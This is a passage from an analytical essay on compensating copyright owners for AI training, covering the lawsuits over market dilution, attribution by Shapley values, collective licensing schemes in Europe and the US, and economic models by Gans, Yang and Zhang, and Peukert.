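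The same problem has arisen in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In November 2026, Microsoft told the court that print sales of 125 of the authors' books had declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot launched than before, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). All 125 came out before 2017. Sales of a book usually drop steeply after publication and then level off, so a slower decline may just reflect the books' age. A better test would compare them with similar books that face less competition from AI. Sales of old books also cannot measure AI's effect on new authors, such as Chhabria's next Agatha Christie.

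PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) records that in October Judge Sidney Stein struck out a supplemental report by the authors' expert Michael Lasinski and barred them from relying on a study of market dilution. Their evidence of direct copying is stronger, since it includes 437 verbatim passages that an expert obtained from 43 of 212 books. These passages identify the books they came from, but they do not prove that anyone read them instead of buying the books.

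### Whether dilution should count

Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright should recognise dilution as a harm. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 outside briefs in the New York case, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The judge had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) described the briefs.

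The Association of American Publishers warned of a flood of machine-written books built on its members' work. The U.S. Copyright Office had already found that the speed and scale of AI output "pose a serious risk of diluting markets", as quoted by the law firm Troutman (2025). Authors Alliance, by contrast, called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep other people's romances off the market.

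Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a test based on the source of the harm. According to his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026), a loss counts if it comes from protected expression or from the invasion of a market that copyright reserves to the owner. It does not count if readers switch to a new book because it shares the original's genre, general style or facts. A million such books would not change this, because scale can worsen a recognised harm without creating a new right.

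Chhabria had a partial answer to this. He thought models write better because they train on the expression in copyrighted books, so the competition comes partly from what copyright protects. Yoo replies that a bare causal link between training and lost sales is not enough. They disagree about whether a competing book must itself contain protected expression, or whether it is enough that the developer copied such expression to make the book possible. Yoo's view fits better with how copyright treats human authors, who learn from novels and then compete with them, while Chhabria's fits better with copyright's purpose of giving people a reason to write.

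A legislature does not have to resolve this, because it can compensate authors for competition even if copyright law never has. But that payment, like Senftleben's output levy, would depend little on whose books the developer used.

### Who pays for proof

Suppose the thriller writer's $6,000 loss is real and an economist would charge $30,000 to prove it. She will not sue, and the developer will pay nothing. Brinsa objects to Gans's scheme because the writer would have to pay her expert before she received any compensation. Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". His formal model avoids the difficulty by assuming that everyone can see each creator's harm once the AI is in use.

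The cost of proof also undermines Kaplow and Shavell's argument for liability rules. If most owners with valid claims never bring them, developers will pay less than the average harm and use works they should leave alone. In the New York case, publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Even at $100 per work, the evidence would cost more than $1 billion.

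Individual proof of harm may not improve developers' behaviour. Kaplow and Shavell argue in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) that measuring harm precisely cannot influence people who could not have known how much harm they would do. A developer choosing a million books cannot tell which thriller writer will lose $6,000 and which will lose nothing. A flat payment equal to the average loss would influence its choice just as much, without requiring experts to assess each writer's loss.

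This is a good reason to use a fixed rate for most works. A fixed rate is less helpful to the writer who lost $6,000 and receives $29. A legislature could let creators with unusually large losses claim more, but those claims would require experts again. It could also make developers pay the reasonable costs of a successful claim. That would help authors with strong evidence, but others would still risk their own money.

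### A share of what the model earns

A tribunal could ignore the owner's loss and base the price on what her work contributes to the model. The obvious measure is how much worse the model would be without her work, but this undervalues works that overlap. Suppose a model earns $60 if its developer trains it on either of two reports of the same election, $70 if he trains it on both, and another $20 if he adds a cookbook. The model earns $90 with all three works. Removing either report costs $10, and removing the cookbook costs $20. Paying each owner that amount would distribute only $40 of the $90 and give the cookbook's owner twice as much as the owner of either report.

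The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method that deals with the overlap. It measures what each work adds when the works arrive one at a time, and averages that amount over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Report A adds | Report B adds | Cookbook adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, cookbook | $60 | $10 | $20 |
| A, cookbook, B | $60 | $10 | $20 |
| B, A, cookbook | $10 | $60 | $20 |
| B, cookbook, A | $10 | $60 | $20 |
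| Cookbook, A, B | $60 | $10 | $20 |
| Cookbook, B, A | $10 | $60 | $20 |
| Average | $35 | $35 | $20 |

The averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the full $90. Works that contribute equally receive equal amounts, and a work that never adds anything receives nothing.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to individual outputs. For a given picture or passage, it defines the value of a group of owners as the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on the group's data would generate that output. If adding one artist's paintings makes a picture eight times as likely, the group's value rises by three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An owner's royalty share is her Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values counted as zero.

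To test this, Wang and colleagues trained an image model on a large art collection without the works of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. When the model produced a picture in one artist's style, the method gave that artist the largest share of the credit. When a picture mixed styles, the method divided the credit among the artists involved. A similar test worked for the logos of four brands. For text, they used a small language model and five sections of the Pile. Given a medical abstract, the method assigned the most credit to a collection of medical abstracts and the next most to a collection of full medical papers. Wikipedia received a little, and the proceedings of the European Parliament, many of which are not in English, received a negative value.

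These are good results for a method that divides money among four or five owners with very different material. Four owners produce only 16 combinations to train on, but twenty produce more than a million. Wang and colleagues expected the method to work best with a handful of owners. They warned that a very small owner's share would be tiny and unreliable, because randomness in training could obscure it. Owners might also pad their collections with other people's pictures to claim more.

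Another limit is that the method only divides a sum of money among owners, so somebody else has to decide how large the sum should be. When Wang and colleagues asked for pictures unrelated to any of the four artists in their experiments, the shares came out nearly equal. They took this as a sign that the method does not favour anyone unfairly. But if a user paid a dollar for such a picture, the four artists would still split whatever part of the dollar went to owners, although none of them had contributed much.

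Researchers have looked for ways to trace an output to its sources with less computation. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues mention, estimates contributions while the model trains, which avoids retraining it on every combination. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain 2025), a report to the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, describes three general approaches. Researchers can change a model's training data or weights and see what happens to its outputs. They can also look for training material that resembles an output. Owners can mark their works before training and look for traces of the marks afterwards.

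Looking for resemblance takes much less computation than retraining, but it can lead to crediting the wrong person. If a hundred websites repeat a novelist's joke, the closest match to a chatbot's version may be on any of them. Marking gives better evidence of cause, but it doesn't work for models that developers have already trained. Errors that would be tolerable in auditing a corpus may be unacceptable when these methods are used to decide who gets paid.

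Kaplow and Shavell's argument requires a price equal to the owner's loss, but even perfect attribution would measure only a work's contribution to the model. A book may contribute a great deal without reducing its author's sales, or contribute almost nothing even though its author strongly objects to its use.

### Prices from other licences

Courts often value a right by looking at what similar rights have sold for. Licences for training data now exist, so a court could start from their prices. But those prices depend on what each side expects a court to do.

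Suppose a developer has already copied a novel worth $40 to it and faces a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $30,000 in damages. It would pay up to $3,000 to settle the claim. If the settlement also includes a licence, an outsider may conclude that training rights in a novel sell for $3,000. The Bartz settlement came to about that much per book and did not license any future training.

The legal risk can also push prices below a book's value. A developer that has not yet copied a novel worth $500 will pay no more than $75 for a licence if copying it without permission carries only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay the statutory minimum of $750.

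Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees as harm because the argument is circular. An owner loses a fee only if she had the right to charge one, which is what the court has to decide. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) adds that licences that provide access to material or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the same court that robust markets for training licences exist and that harm to them counts.

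The circularity matters less to a legislature that has already decided owners should be paid. It can ask what owners would charge if they clearly had the right to refuse. But it cannot answer that question from the available prices either, because they were set when nobody knew whether owners had that right.

Licence prices also come only from owners who agreed to sell. In the example of the million works, owners who would lose $10 may sell for $15 or $20, and those who would lose $200 never sell. A tribunal that looked only at completed deals might set the price at $15, about half the average loss of $29. It would have no sign of the error, because refusals produce no price. The opposite bias arises if developers license the best works first, since the price of a recent bestseller is a poor guide to the value of an old forum post.

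### When no single work matters

A developer needs a corpus but hardly needs any particular work in it, which is a problem for all these methods. Farchy and Blain note that removing even a whole dataset from the main phase of training only weakly affects a model's performance.

Suppose a million works together are worth $40 million to a developer, and each extra work adds less than the one before. For example, a fraction *t* of the works might be worth 40(2*t* − *t*²) million dollars. Half of the works would then provide three-quarters of the value, and the last would add almost nothing. Removing a single work from the full set would cost the developer four thousandths of a cent. If it paid every owner that amount, a million people would share $40. If it paid every owner the average value of a work, they would receive $40 million and the developer would have nothing left for its own costs.

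Shapley's method can produce a figure between these extremes if it treats the developer as a participant whose contribution is also indispensable. On the formula above, the developer would keep about $26.7 million and each owner would get about $13.33. But if all the owners acted as one body that could withhold the entire corpus, there would be only two participants, each useless without the other. They would split the money equally, and each work would earn $20. The difference comes only from how the owners are organised, since the books and the model are the same. The calculation is exact, but it depends on a choice about who counts as a participant.

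The same pattern makes it cheaper to respect individual refusals. In the earlier example, leaving out the 100,000 works whose owners would lose $200 reduced the corpus's value by $4 million. Under the new formula, it reduces the value by only $400,000, because the remaining works can largely replace them. The total gain rises from $23.4 million to $27 million. The case for overriding an author who objects is therefore weak when her book adds little. It becomes stronger if most authors object, or if a whole category of work would disappear from the corpus.

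For owners who do not object, setting one price for the corpus and dividing the money by a simple rule makes more sense than pricing each book. Farchy and Blain suggest basing rates on what an AI system is for. Developers would pay a basic rate for general-purpose models, a higher rate for specialised cultural and media models, and the highest rate for models whose output competes with human work. Farchy and Blain reject separate rates for different stages of training, even though a relevant dataset is worth much more when a developer is adapting a finished model to a special task. A developer could buy data at the low rate for general training and then use it for such an adaptation, which owners would struggle to detect.

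A system's purpose is easier to observe than its training, but categories based on purpose can set the wrong rate. A general-purpose chatbot can both write thrillers and answer tax questions. It may take more sales from novelists than any specialised fiction model, yet it would pay the lowest rate.

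## Collective licensing: between consent and compulsion

Collecting societies like ASCAP could negotiate these rates instead of having a tribunal set them, and sell developers one licence for many owners' works. Before joining a society, a novelist needs to know how much of her power to refuse permission she would give up and who would then hold it.

### Who can still refuse

Collective licences take four forms, which differ in who can still turn a developer down.

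| Form | Whose works the licence covers | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Members' works | Any owner, by not joining; the society, on behalf of its members |
| Extended | Works of members and of similar non-members | Any owner, by opting out; the society, on behalf of the rest |
| Mandatory management | Every work of a given kind | Only the society |
| Statutory | Every work of a given kind | Nobody |

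A voluntary collective licence starts from a property rule, since developers can use a novel only if its owner has joined the collecting society. But any novelist who has not joined can still sue. *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024), a presentation at Queen Mary University of London, traces extended licensing to Sweden in the early 1960s, where it was a response to this "outsider problem". The law applies the society's terms to non-members too, unless they opt out. An owner who says nothing lets developers use her work, as she does under Article 4 of the EU directive, but under an extended licence they have to pay for it.

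Article 12 of the same directive lets EU countries create extended licences where getting permission from each owner is "typically onerous and impractical". The society must represent enough owners of the relevant kind of work, treat non-members equally and let them opt out at any time.

Under mandatory management, the owner still has an exclusive right, but only the collecting society can exercise it. EU law has long treated cable retransmission this way, so most owners of rights in a film cannot refuse a cable company themselves. A property rule protects the owners as a group, but each owner has only a claim to a share of the proceeds. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* distinguishes this from a statutory licence, under which the society cannot refuse either. India's plan is a statutory licence of this kind.

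Collecting societies often have less power to refuse than the table suggests. Under a settlement with the US government, ASCAP must license anyone who applies, and a federal court sets the fee if they cannot agree. German law also requires collecting societies to license on reasonable terms. A property rule protects a novelist's rights until she joins such a society, and a liability rule protects them afterwards. If she objects to AI on principle, she should withhold her training rights, which EU law lets her do while the society manages her other rights.

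### From the developer's payment to the creator

Suppose a society represents the owners of 200,000 books, and a developer with $50 million of revenue pays 2 per cent of that revenue for a licence. The fee passes through six steps before it reaches an author.

| Step | What happens in the example | Does it need a record of the works used? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Owners authorise the society to license 200,000 books | No |
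| Tariff | The developer pays 2 per cent of revenue, or $1 million | Only if the price depends on the works |
| Usage report | The developer lists the 50,000 books it used | Yes |
| Matching | The society finds the owners of 45,000 of them | Yes |
| Deductions | The society keeps 5 per cent, or $50,000 | No |
| Payout | Each book earns $19, and $95,000 waits for missing owners | Yes, if the money is to follow use |

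The mandate must come from whoever holds the training rights. That may be the author or her publisher, so British societies collect mandates from both. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), the British publishers' society, keeps a little over 5 per cent of the money it handles, which is close to the deduction in the example.

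A collecting society can easily match a file to a book when the file comes with an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition of a book. If the developer has stripped out the title page, the society has to compare the text with books it knows. If the text is a forum post signed with a nickname, the society may have nothing to compare it with.

Without a usage report, the society would still collect its $1 million but would have to guess how to divide it. If it paid all 200,000 books equally, each would earn $4.75, and three-quarters of the money would go to owners whose books the developer never used. Dividing the money in proportion to sales would favour bestsellers, even if the developer had trained mainly on obscure books.

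*Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) describes collecting societies as "uniquely equipped" to help rightsholders earn money from their rights. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), an American organisation that sells collective licences, published the paper. Societies have long experience with mandates, tariffs and payouts, but usage reports will be harder to obtain for AI than for radio, because anyone can note what a station plays but a society cannot watch a model being trained.

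### The licences on offer

Music has the most developed licences. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets users make songs with AI. STIM charges licence fees and a share of revenue, and requires customers to use software that traces the model's output back to members' songs. The software's estimates replace usage reports, and they have all the weaknesses of attribution methods.

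The German society GEMA presented a model licence in 2024 under which a company offering AI-generated music would pay 30 per cent of its net income. That is at least twenty times the rate of the levy Mistral proposed. It helps explain the gap that a music generator depends almost wholly on music, while a chatbot draws on every kind of text. GEMA has had to press its claims in court, and in its case against OpenAI, a Munich court found that a model's memorisation of song lyrics can infringe copyright.

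Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, together with the publishers' body PLS and the authors' society ALCS, announced a licence for published text. Mondaq's *UK's Collective Licensing Initiative Aims to Harmonize AI and Copyright Law* reports that copyright owners would have to opt in, and that the licence would cover training, the later adaptation of a model, and retrieval. The three bodies planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. PLS takes non-exclusive mandates, so a publisher that joins can still license its work directly to a developer.

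In 2024, the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States added AI use to the annual licence it sells to businesses, allowing a company to use articles in AI systems for its own staff. It has since introduced a separate collective AI licence.

These societies have published little about who has bought the licences or what they paid. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list that the rightsholders' group last updated in October 2026, describes the market as "robust and expanding", but it counts individual deals and partnerships alongside collective licences. The Council of the EU described collective licensing for AI training as still rare, based on EU governments' answers to a questionnaire in 2025. By contrast, a British Film Institute study counted more than 79 individual agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025.

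A dispute in Denmark shows why collective licences have few customers. By its own account in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026), DPCMO, which represents the country's press publishers, spent several years trying to negotiate with OpenAI. The culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025, but OpenAI declined to take part and the mediator stepped down. DPCMO then went to court, arguing that OpenAI trained on Danish articles before the summer of 2023, when Denmark had not yet adopted the Article 4 exception and publishers had no way to opt out.

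If DPCMO wins, other developers will have a reason to take its licence. Until then, OpenAI can weigh the price of the licence against the expected cost of losing in court, as any developer would if a single novelist offered it a licence. A collecting society lowers the cost of reaching an agreement and can afford a lawsuit that a small publisher could not, but it cannot sell a licence to a developer that thinks it doesn't need one.

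### Doubts about Nordic licences

Developers may be right that they do not need permission for some of what these societies sell. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's Ministry of Finance, examines this question for the Nordic societies. She thinks it is clear that a company needs permission to include protected works in an AI system's output, and equally clear that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers. She therefore asks whether societies comply with the EU's directive on collective rights management when they extend their licences to such uses.

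That directive requires societies to negotiate in good faith and to charge prices that are reasonable in relation to the value of the rights. If a society charges a university for mining articles that the university can already mine for free under Article 3, the licence gives the university no new rights, so a reasonable price is zero. The society could answer that the boundaries of the exceptions are uncertain and that its licence spares the university the cost of finding out. That argument is fair for the training of commercial models, at least until the Court of Justice rules, but weak for academic research.

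The problem will grow if the Court agrees with Szpunar's provisional view that the Article 4 exception can cover training. A society could then license training only where somebody has validly reserved the rights. It can reserve them for members who authorise it, as the French society SACEM did in 2023, but it has no such authority over non-members, which undermines the extended licence.

If a non-member has not reserved her rights, developers are already free to train on her work, so the collecting society has nothing to license. If she has reserved them, she has already objected to unlicensed training, but an extended licence would still cover her work unless she objected again. *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, the second part of a Kluwer Copyright Blog series, calls this a "double-opt-out". The licence would suit owners who reserve their rights only because they want to be paid,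 but it would also cover the work of owners who do not want it used for training.

Spain tried to create an extended licence for AI in a draft decree of November 2024. The decree would have given developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner left the scheme, but it did not specify how this would apply to a model already trained on the work. Authors' organisations opposed the decree, and the government withdrew it two months later.

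In *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, Havlíková (2026) assesses voluntary, extended and statutory licences for the EU. She thinks extended licences could be the most balanced compromise, but that a national scheme would apply only within one country and could make developers pay twice for works they had already licensed directly. She prefers voluntary licences supported by shared digital infrastructure, modelled on the systems that handle billions of small transactions in online advertising. In an earlier Kluwer Copyright Blog post, Damian Flisak is more favourable to extended licences. He argues that only a few leading rights owners have a realistic chance of claiming payment individually, so most would gain from having a collecting society bargain for them, even though they would lose some control.

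### Samuelson's assessment

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, assessed the feasibility of collective licensing in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the journal's feature on law and AI, summarises her conclusions. She finds that large publishers may manage to license their works, but that transaction costs make collective licensing infeasible for individual authors without some intervention. She also considers payments fixed by statute and levies on commercial models, and sees normative, economic and practical problems that any scheme would have to solve.

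Samuelson had set out many of her reasons in a talk the previous November, *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025). General-purpose models learn from material that people all over the world have posted online, and nobody has complete information about who owns it. Even for books, it is unclear whether authors or publishers hold the training rights. Outside music, the United States has few collecting societies. She doubts that the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) has the rights to license training on the necessary scale. CCC also lacks the data, and developers need files as well as permission, which is one reason they deal with publishers.

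A compulsory licence would remove the need to find owners before training, but Samuelson thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one. She also doubts anyone could design a sound one while it is so unclear how much each work contributes to a model. In her judgement, transaction costs "would likely swamp payouts".

She supports her scepticism with history. In the 2000s Google scanned millions of library books, and authors and publishers sued. The two sides proposed a settlement under which Google would pay $60 a book and could sell access to all the books whose owners did not opt out. It would pass 63 per cent of the revenue to a registry for owners and keep the rest. The settlement would have worked as an extended licence, created by a class action instead of a statute. The judge rejected it in 2011 and suggested that an opt-in version would have met many of the objections. The U.S. Copyright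 Office later proposed a collective licence with the same goal, and most respondents opposed it.

Congress did pass an earlier levy, in 1992, on digital audio recorders to compensate music owners for home copying. After lobbying by the computer industry, the law excluded hard drives, and people soon copied their music onto devices the levy didn't cover. A licence for AI training could fail in the same way if developers moved their training to a country without one.

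The Google Books precedent is less discouraging than Samuelson suggests, because the judge objected to how the parties had created the scheme, not to the idea of a registry paying owners. Since then, the Bartz settlement has paid for hundreds of thousands of books on an opt-out basis. But it covered only past copying, and its books had registrations and ISBNs, which make them about the easiest works to match to their owners.

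### Coverage and small payments

Leading language models train on trillions of words and word fragments from the public web, and no collecting society represents the people who wrote most of them. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, argues that "licensing does not scale." Open Future likewise argues that even a well-functioning licensing market could not cover most training content.

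Publishers' advocates reply that a manageable number of licences would cover most professionally produced work. Both claims can be true, because they concern different material. A collecting society for novels or songs can be useful without representing bloggers. But if developers can train on the rest of the web without a licence, that limits what the society can charge. If they need consent for all of it, licensed books alone will not give them a corpus of the size they now use.

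The strength of the objection about small payments depends on who receives them. In the example above, an author who splits the money equally with her publisher gets $9.50 for a book the developer used. If the society had to spend $15 to check a new member's identity and open an account for her, paying her would cost more than she receives. If she already belongs to the society and gets a yearly payment for photocopying, the society spends almost nothing extra to add the $9.50. Samuelson's warning about payouts is therefore convincing for people who write forum posts and blogs, but much less so for novelists, journalists and songwriters whom societies already pay.

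In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens says Samuelson has raised "just about every objection conceivable". One objection he lists from her earlier work is that a developer may use the same work once or many times. If the developer trains a new model each year and the tariff is a share of yearly revenue, the author receives her $9.50 every year. Under a single fee for training, she might be paid once for a use that affects her income for decades. Some advocates for owners oppose extended licences and levies because they fear that one sale for training could use up most of a work's value.

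### Who keeps the money

A collecting society can collect fees efficiently without the money reaching creators. In October 2026 Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam argued that payment schemes defended in the name of creators' human rights could end up "leaving creators themselves with little or nothing". Publishers, labels and studios often own the copyright, so strengthening it may benefit only them.

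Izyumenko's argument, as Rijo explains, depends on the difference between two rights. The first is the fundamental right to intellectual property, which the European Parliament invoked in its March 2026 resolution on AI and which a company that has bought a copyright can also claim. The second, in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, protects a person's interests in a work "of which [she or] he is the author". A licence that pays only the publisher does nothing to protect those interests. Izyumenko also examines a general levy for culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator, and finds a weakness in both.

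Creators can still have reason to want collective licences, because a society can divide the money before it reaches the publisher. In Britain, ALCS pays authors directly and PLS pays publishers, so an author need not rely on her publisher to pass on her share. But the division can cause bitter disputes. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the writers' society VG Wort had wrongly given publishers a share of money legally due to authors. EU legislators responded in 2019 by allowing countries to grant publishers a share of such payments.

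Performers often have a weaker position than writers, because record labels own the recordings. Sanganee (2026) reports in *Nordisk kunstnerfront* that Nordic musicians' and performers' organisations joined forces in June to demand collective agreements on AI. They complained that labels and technology companies were making deals in secret and without them. A collective licence sold to developers would not meet this demand if the labels still decided how to share the proceeds. The performers also need to bargain collectively with the labels.

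The usual argument for payment may not apply to academic work. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* points out that researchers seldom earn money directly from their papers. A licence for scientific articles could therefore bring publishers new income without giving scientists more reason to write.

### One seller

When many owners sell through one society, they stop competing on price. Whether this harms developers depends on whether the works are complements or substitutes. A song and its recording are complements, and by Cournot's reasoning a joint seller would charge less for the pair than separate owners would in total. Two novels are closer to substitutes. A developer can bargain down one novelist's price by threatening to buy from another, but not if both sell only through the same society. In the earlier calculation with Shapley values, the payment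 per work rose from $13.33 to $20 when the owners acted as one.

The International Center for Law & Economics warns that a single mandatory pool of owners could become a monopoly. Samuelson asks whether owners would need an exemption from American antitrust law to agree on prices at all. In BMI v. CBS, the Supreme Court held that blanket music licences are not automatically illegal price-fixing. It reasoned that immediate access to millions of songs is a different product from any one song, and that broadcasters could still get licences from songwriters individually. An AI licence with non-exclusive mandates could rely on the same defence, but mandatory management could not, because it prevents developers from getting licences directly from owners.

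Some scholars want owners to have more market power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) calls on journalists, researchers and other producers of information to form industry-wide joint ventures and bargain with AI companies over training rights. Joint bargaining has some appeal when a freelance journalist faces a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the same tariff would apply to a start-up without that bargaining power.

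Supporters of standard licences answer that private deals are worse for start-ups. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that only a few large companies can afford exclusive archives, and that a collective or statutory licence would open them to everyone. Samuelson worries instead that a licensing duty would make entry harder for newcomers, which established companies that trained for free might welcome. A tariff based on revenue would ease her worry, because a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing, but a large minimum fee would still make entry harder.

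European competition law also limits how a dominant society can calculate its tariff. Two Swedish television channels challenged STIM for charging them a share of their revenue. In 2008 the Court of Justice allowed this, provided that the charge was broadly proportionate to the music they broadcast and no other method could measure that use more precisely without a disproportionate increase in cost. If judges apply the same test to AI, a society may have to stop charging a flat share of revenue once developers can report at reasonable cost which works they trained on. A developer that uses few of the society's books could then demand a lower price than one that uses them all.

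## What economic models predict for investment by developers and creators

The price of training data affects how much novelists write and how much developers spend on their AI systems. Economists model these effects by setting out what each party wants, who moves first and what everyone knows, then working out what people would do under different rules. Recent models of training data lead to conflicting conclusions, in large part because they rest on different assumptions about things nobody has measured. One model supports compensation for harm, another a statutory licence, and a third a collecting body strong enough to resist pressure from developers. In a fourth, creators can lose their customers as a result of being paid.

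### Gans: compensation after launch

Gans's model has many creators and one developer. The law sets the rule, each creator chooses the quality of her work, and the developer chooses the quality of its AI system. Everyone learns how much harm each creator suffers only after launch. Creators and the developer then set their prices, and consumers buy. Nobody can negotiate a licence before training.

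The harm, ρ, is the chance that someone who uses the AI system can get a creator's work from it without buying the original. A creator earns the most by charging a price that half of her potential readers will pay. A work of quality x then earns her x(1 − ρ)/4 and costs her x²/2 to make. If she expects no compensation, she therefore chooses a quality of (1 − ρ)/4, where ρ is the average harm because she doesn't yet know her own.

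An AI system of quality y is worth y to users and costs the developer y²/2 to build without creators' works. Training on them divides this cost by 1 + γx, where γ measures how useful the works are for training. The developer chooses a quality of 1 + γx if it can train on the works and 1 if it can't. The table shows the results when γ is 1 and the average ρ is 20 per cent. Welfare is the value consumers get from the works and the AI system, minus the cost of producing both.

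| Rule | Quality of creators' work | Quality of the AI system | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copyright | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| No copyright | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Developer compensates all harm | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.69 |

Full copyright gives creators a good reason to invest but stops the developer from training. Without copyright, the developer trains on everything and creators invest less. Compensation preserves creators' incentives and allows training. If only creators whose harm exceeds a threshold can claim compensation, as Gans proposes, the result falls between the no-copyright and compensation outcomes.

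Free use is better than full copyright in this model when γ exceeds ρ²/2(1 − ρ). If the average ρ is 20 per cent, γ has to exceed only 0.025, which means access to every work reduces the cost of a given AI system by about half a per cent. If the average ρ is 50 per cent, the saving has to be about 3 per cent. Full copyright is therefore better only if the works are nearly useless for training or the harm is very large.

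This result depends on the assumption that nobody can bargain, under which full copyright prevents all training. In a draft from April 2024, Gans also modelled a single creator who negotiates with a developer after finishing her work and before training begins. Allowing them to bargain changes the ranking, so that copyright produces more welfare than no copyright. The law affects the terms of the deal, and a creator who expects better terms invests more in her work.

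The size of ρ is also uncertain. According to *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), a study for the European Parliament, extracting the first Harry Potter novel from a language model would take at least 17 minutes and cost about $30. A used copy costs less than $2. If harm comes only from copying of this kind, ρ is close to zero, and compensation would hardly differ from free use. If close imitations also count as harm, ρ could be much larger.

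In this model, creators invest at most half of what would be best for society, even when they are fully compensated. A creator cannot charge her keenest readers all that her work is worth to them. She also earns nothing for what her work adds to the AI system, because compensation depends only on her lost sales.

### When old data run out

In Gans's model, the developer trains once, on works that creators have just made. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, add a second period, in which the developer can improve its AI system, but only with works that people made without AI in the first period. The most skilled creators produce their own work, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled produce nothing.

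If the developer already has plenty of old material, training without paying creators benefits everyone, since the AI system improves and creators can use it. If old material is scarce, the developer needs new work from people who could use its AI system instead of doing the work themselves. Free training gives them less reason to do that work, so the next version of the system has less data to train on. When data are scarce, a government that cares most about AI progress should therefore make developers pay more than a government that cares most about consumers would.

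The best rule also depends on whether works made with AI get copyright protection. Strong protection makes AI more attractive to creators, which reduces the supply of human-made work. Yang and Zhang find that when data are scarce, free training speeds up AI development if this protection is weak and slows it down if the protection is strong.

### Peukert: a royalty to fund new works

Peukert puts dollar figures on a similar argument. His parties are users, developers and creators. The law decides whether developers need consent and whether they pay a royalty. Creators may then opt in or out where the rule allows it, developers sell access to AI, and the royalties pay for new works. The central equation is:

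value of AI to users = coverage^2.88 × stock of works × freshness^0.5

Coverage is the share of existing works that developers can train on. Freshness is the ratio of new works to the number needed to replace works that have gone out of date. Peukert assumes that 1.5 per cent of the stock loses its value each month, so half of it is out of date after about four years. Freshness cannot exceed 1, so new works beyond the replacement level add nothing. The best royalty is therefore the lowest one that pays for enough replacements.

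Peukert compares a statutory licence with a licensing market in which owners and developers have equal bargaining power. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Statutory licence | Licensing market |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | 96.7 | 54.9 |
| Developers' profit | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Creators' income after the cost of new works | about 0 | 32.2 |
| Administration | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Total welfare | 98.8 | 84.6 |

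A free exception for training produces $79.8 billion. An exception with an opt-out produces only $73.9 billion, because opt-outs remove some works from training and nobody pays for new ones. Users gain most from the statutory licence, but they also pay most of the cost of royalties through higher prices. Creators together receive about $2.2 billion, but they spend almost all of it making the extra works and are left with $3 million.

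Peukert calls the best royalty modest, and it is small compared with the gain to users. But if creators receive $2.2 billion and developers keep $2.3 billion, the royalty takes about half of developers' revenue. Even GEMA asks music generators for only 30 per cent. Peukert's model assumes revenue of about $2.25 billion a year, based on an estimate for the United States in 2025, so a larger industry could raise the same sum with a lower rate.

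In the simulated licensing market, owners take more than 95 per cent of revenue. Peukert assumes that developers compete fiercely and earn thin margins, so they pass high royalties on to users, many of whom stop buying. The market does badly mainly because creators are paid too much. Its higher administrative costs account for only $3.5 billion of the $14.2 billion gap.

A royalty that is too low does more damage than one that is too high, because it leads creators to produce too few new works and makes AI less useful to everyone. With a royalty that is too high, users pay slightly more and administration costs rise, but creators still make the works. By Peukert's equations, raising half the necessary money would cost society almost $10 billion a year, while raising twice the necessary amount would cost about $0.3 billion. The difference would be smaller if developers had more market power,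 because royalties would then raise prices further above the efficient level.

Peukert warns that his figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and several of the inputs are weak. The model raises coverage, the share of works used in training, to the power of 2.88, so an AI system trained on half of all works would be worth only 14 per cent as much to users as one trained on all of them. This conflicts with the evidence of diminishing returns to data that Peukert reviews. He estimated the exponent from how subjects are distributed across LAION's image dataset, and it may exaggerate the damage from opt-outs.

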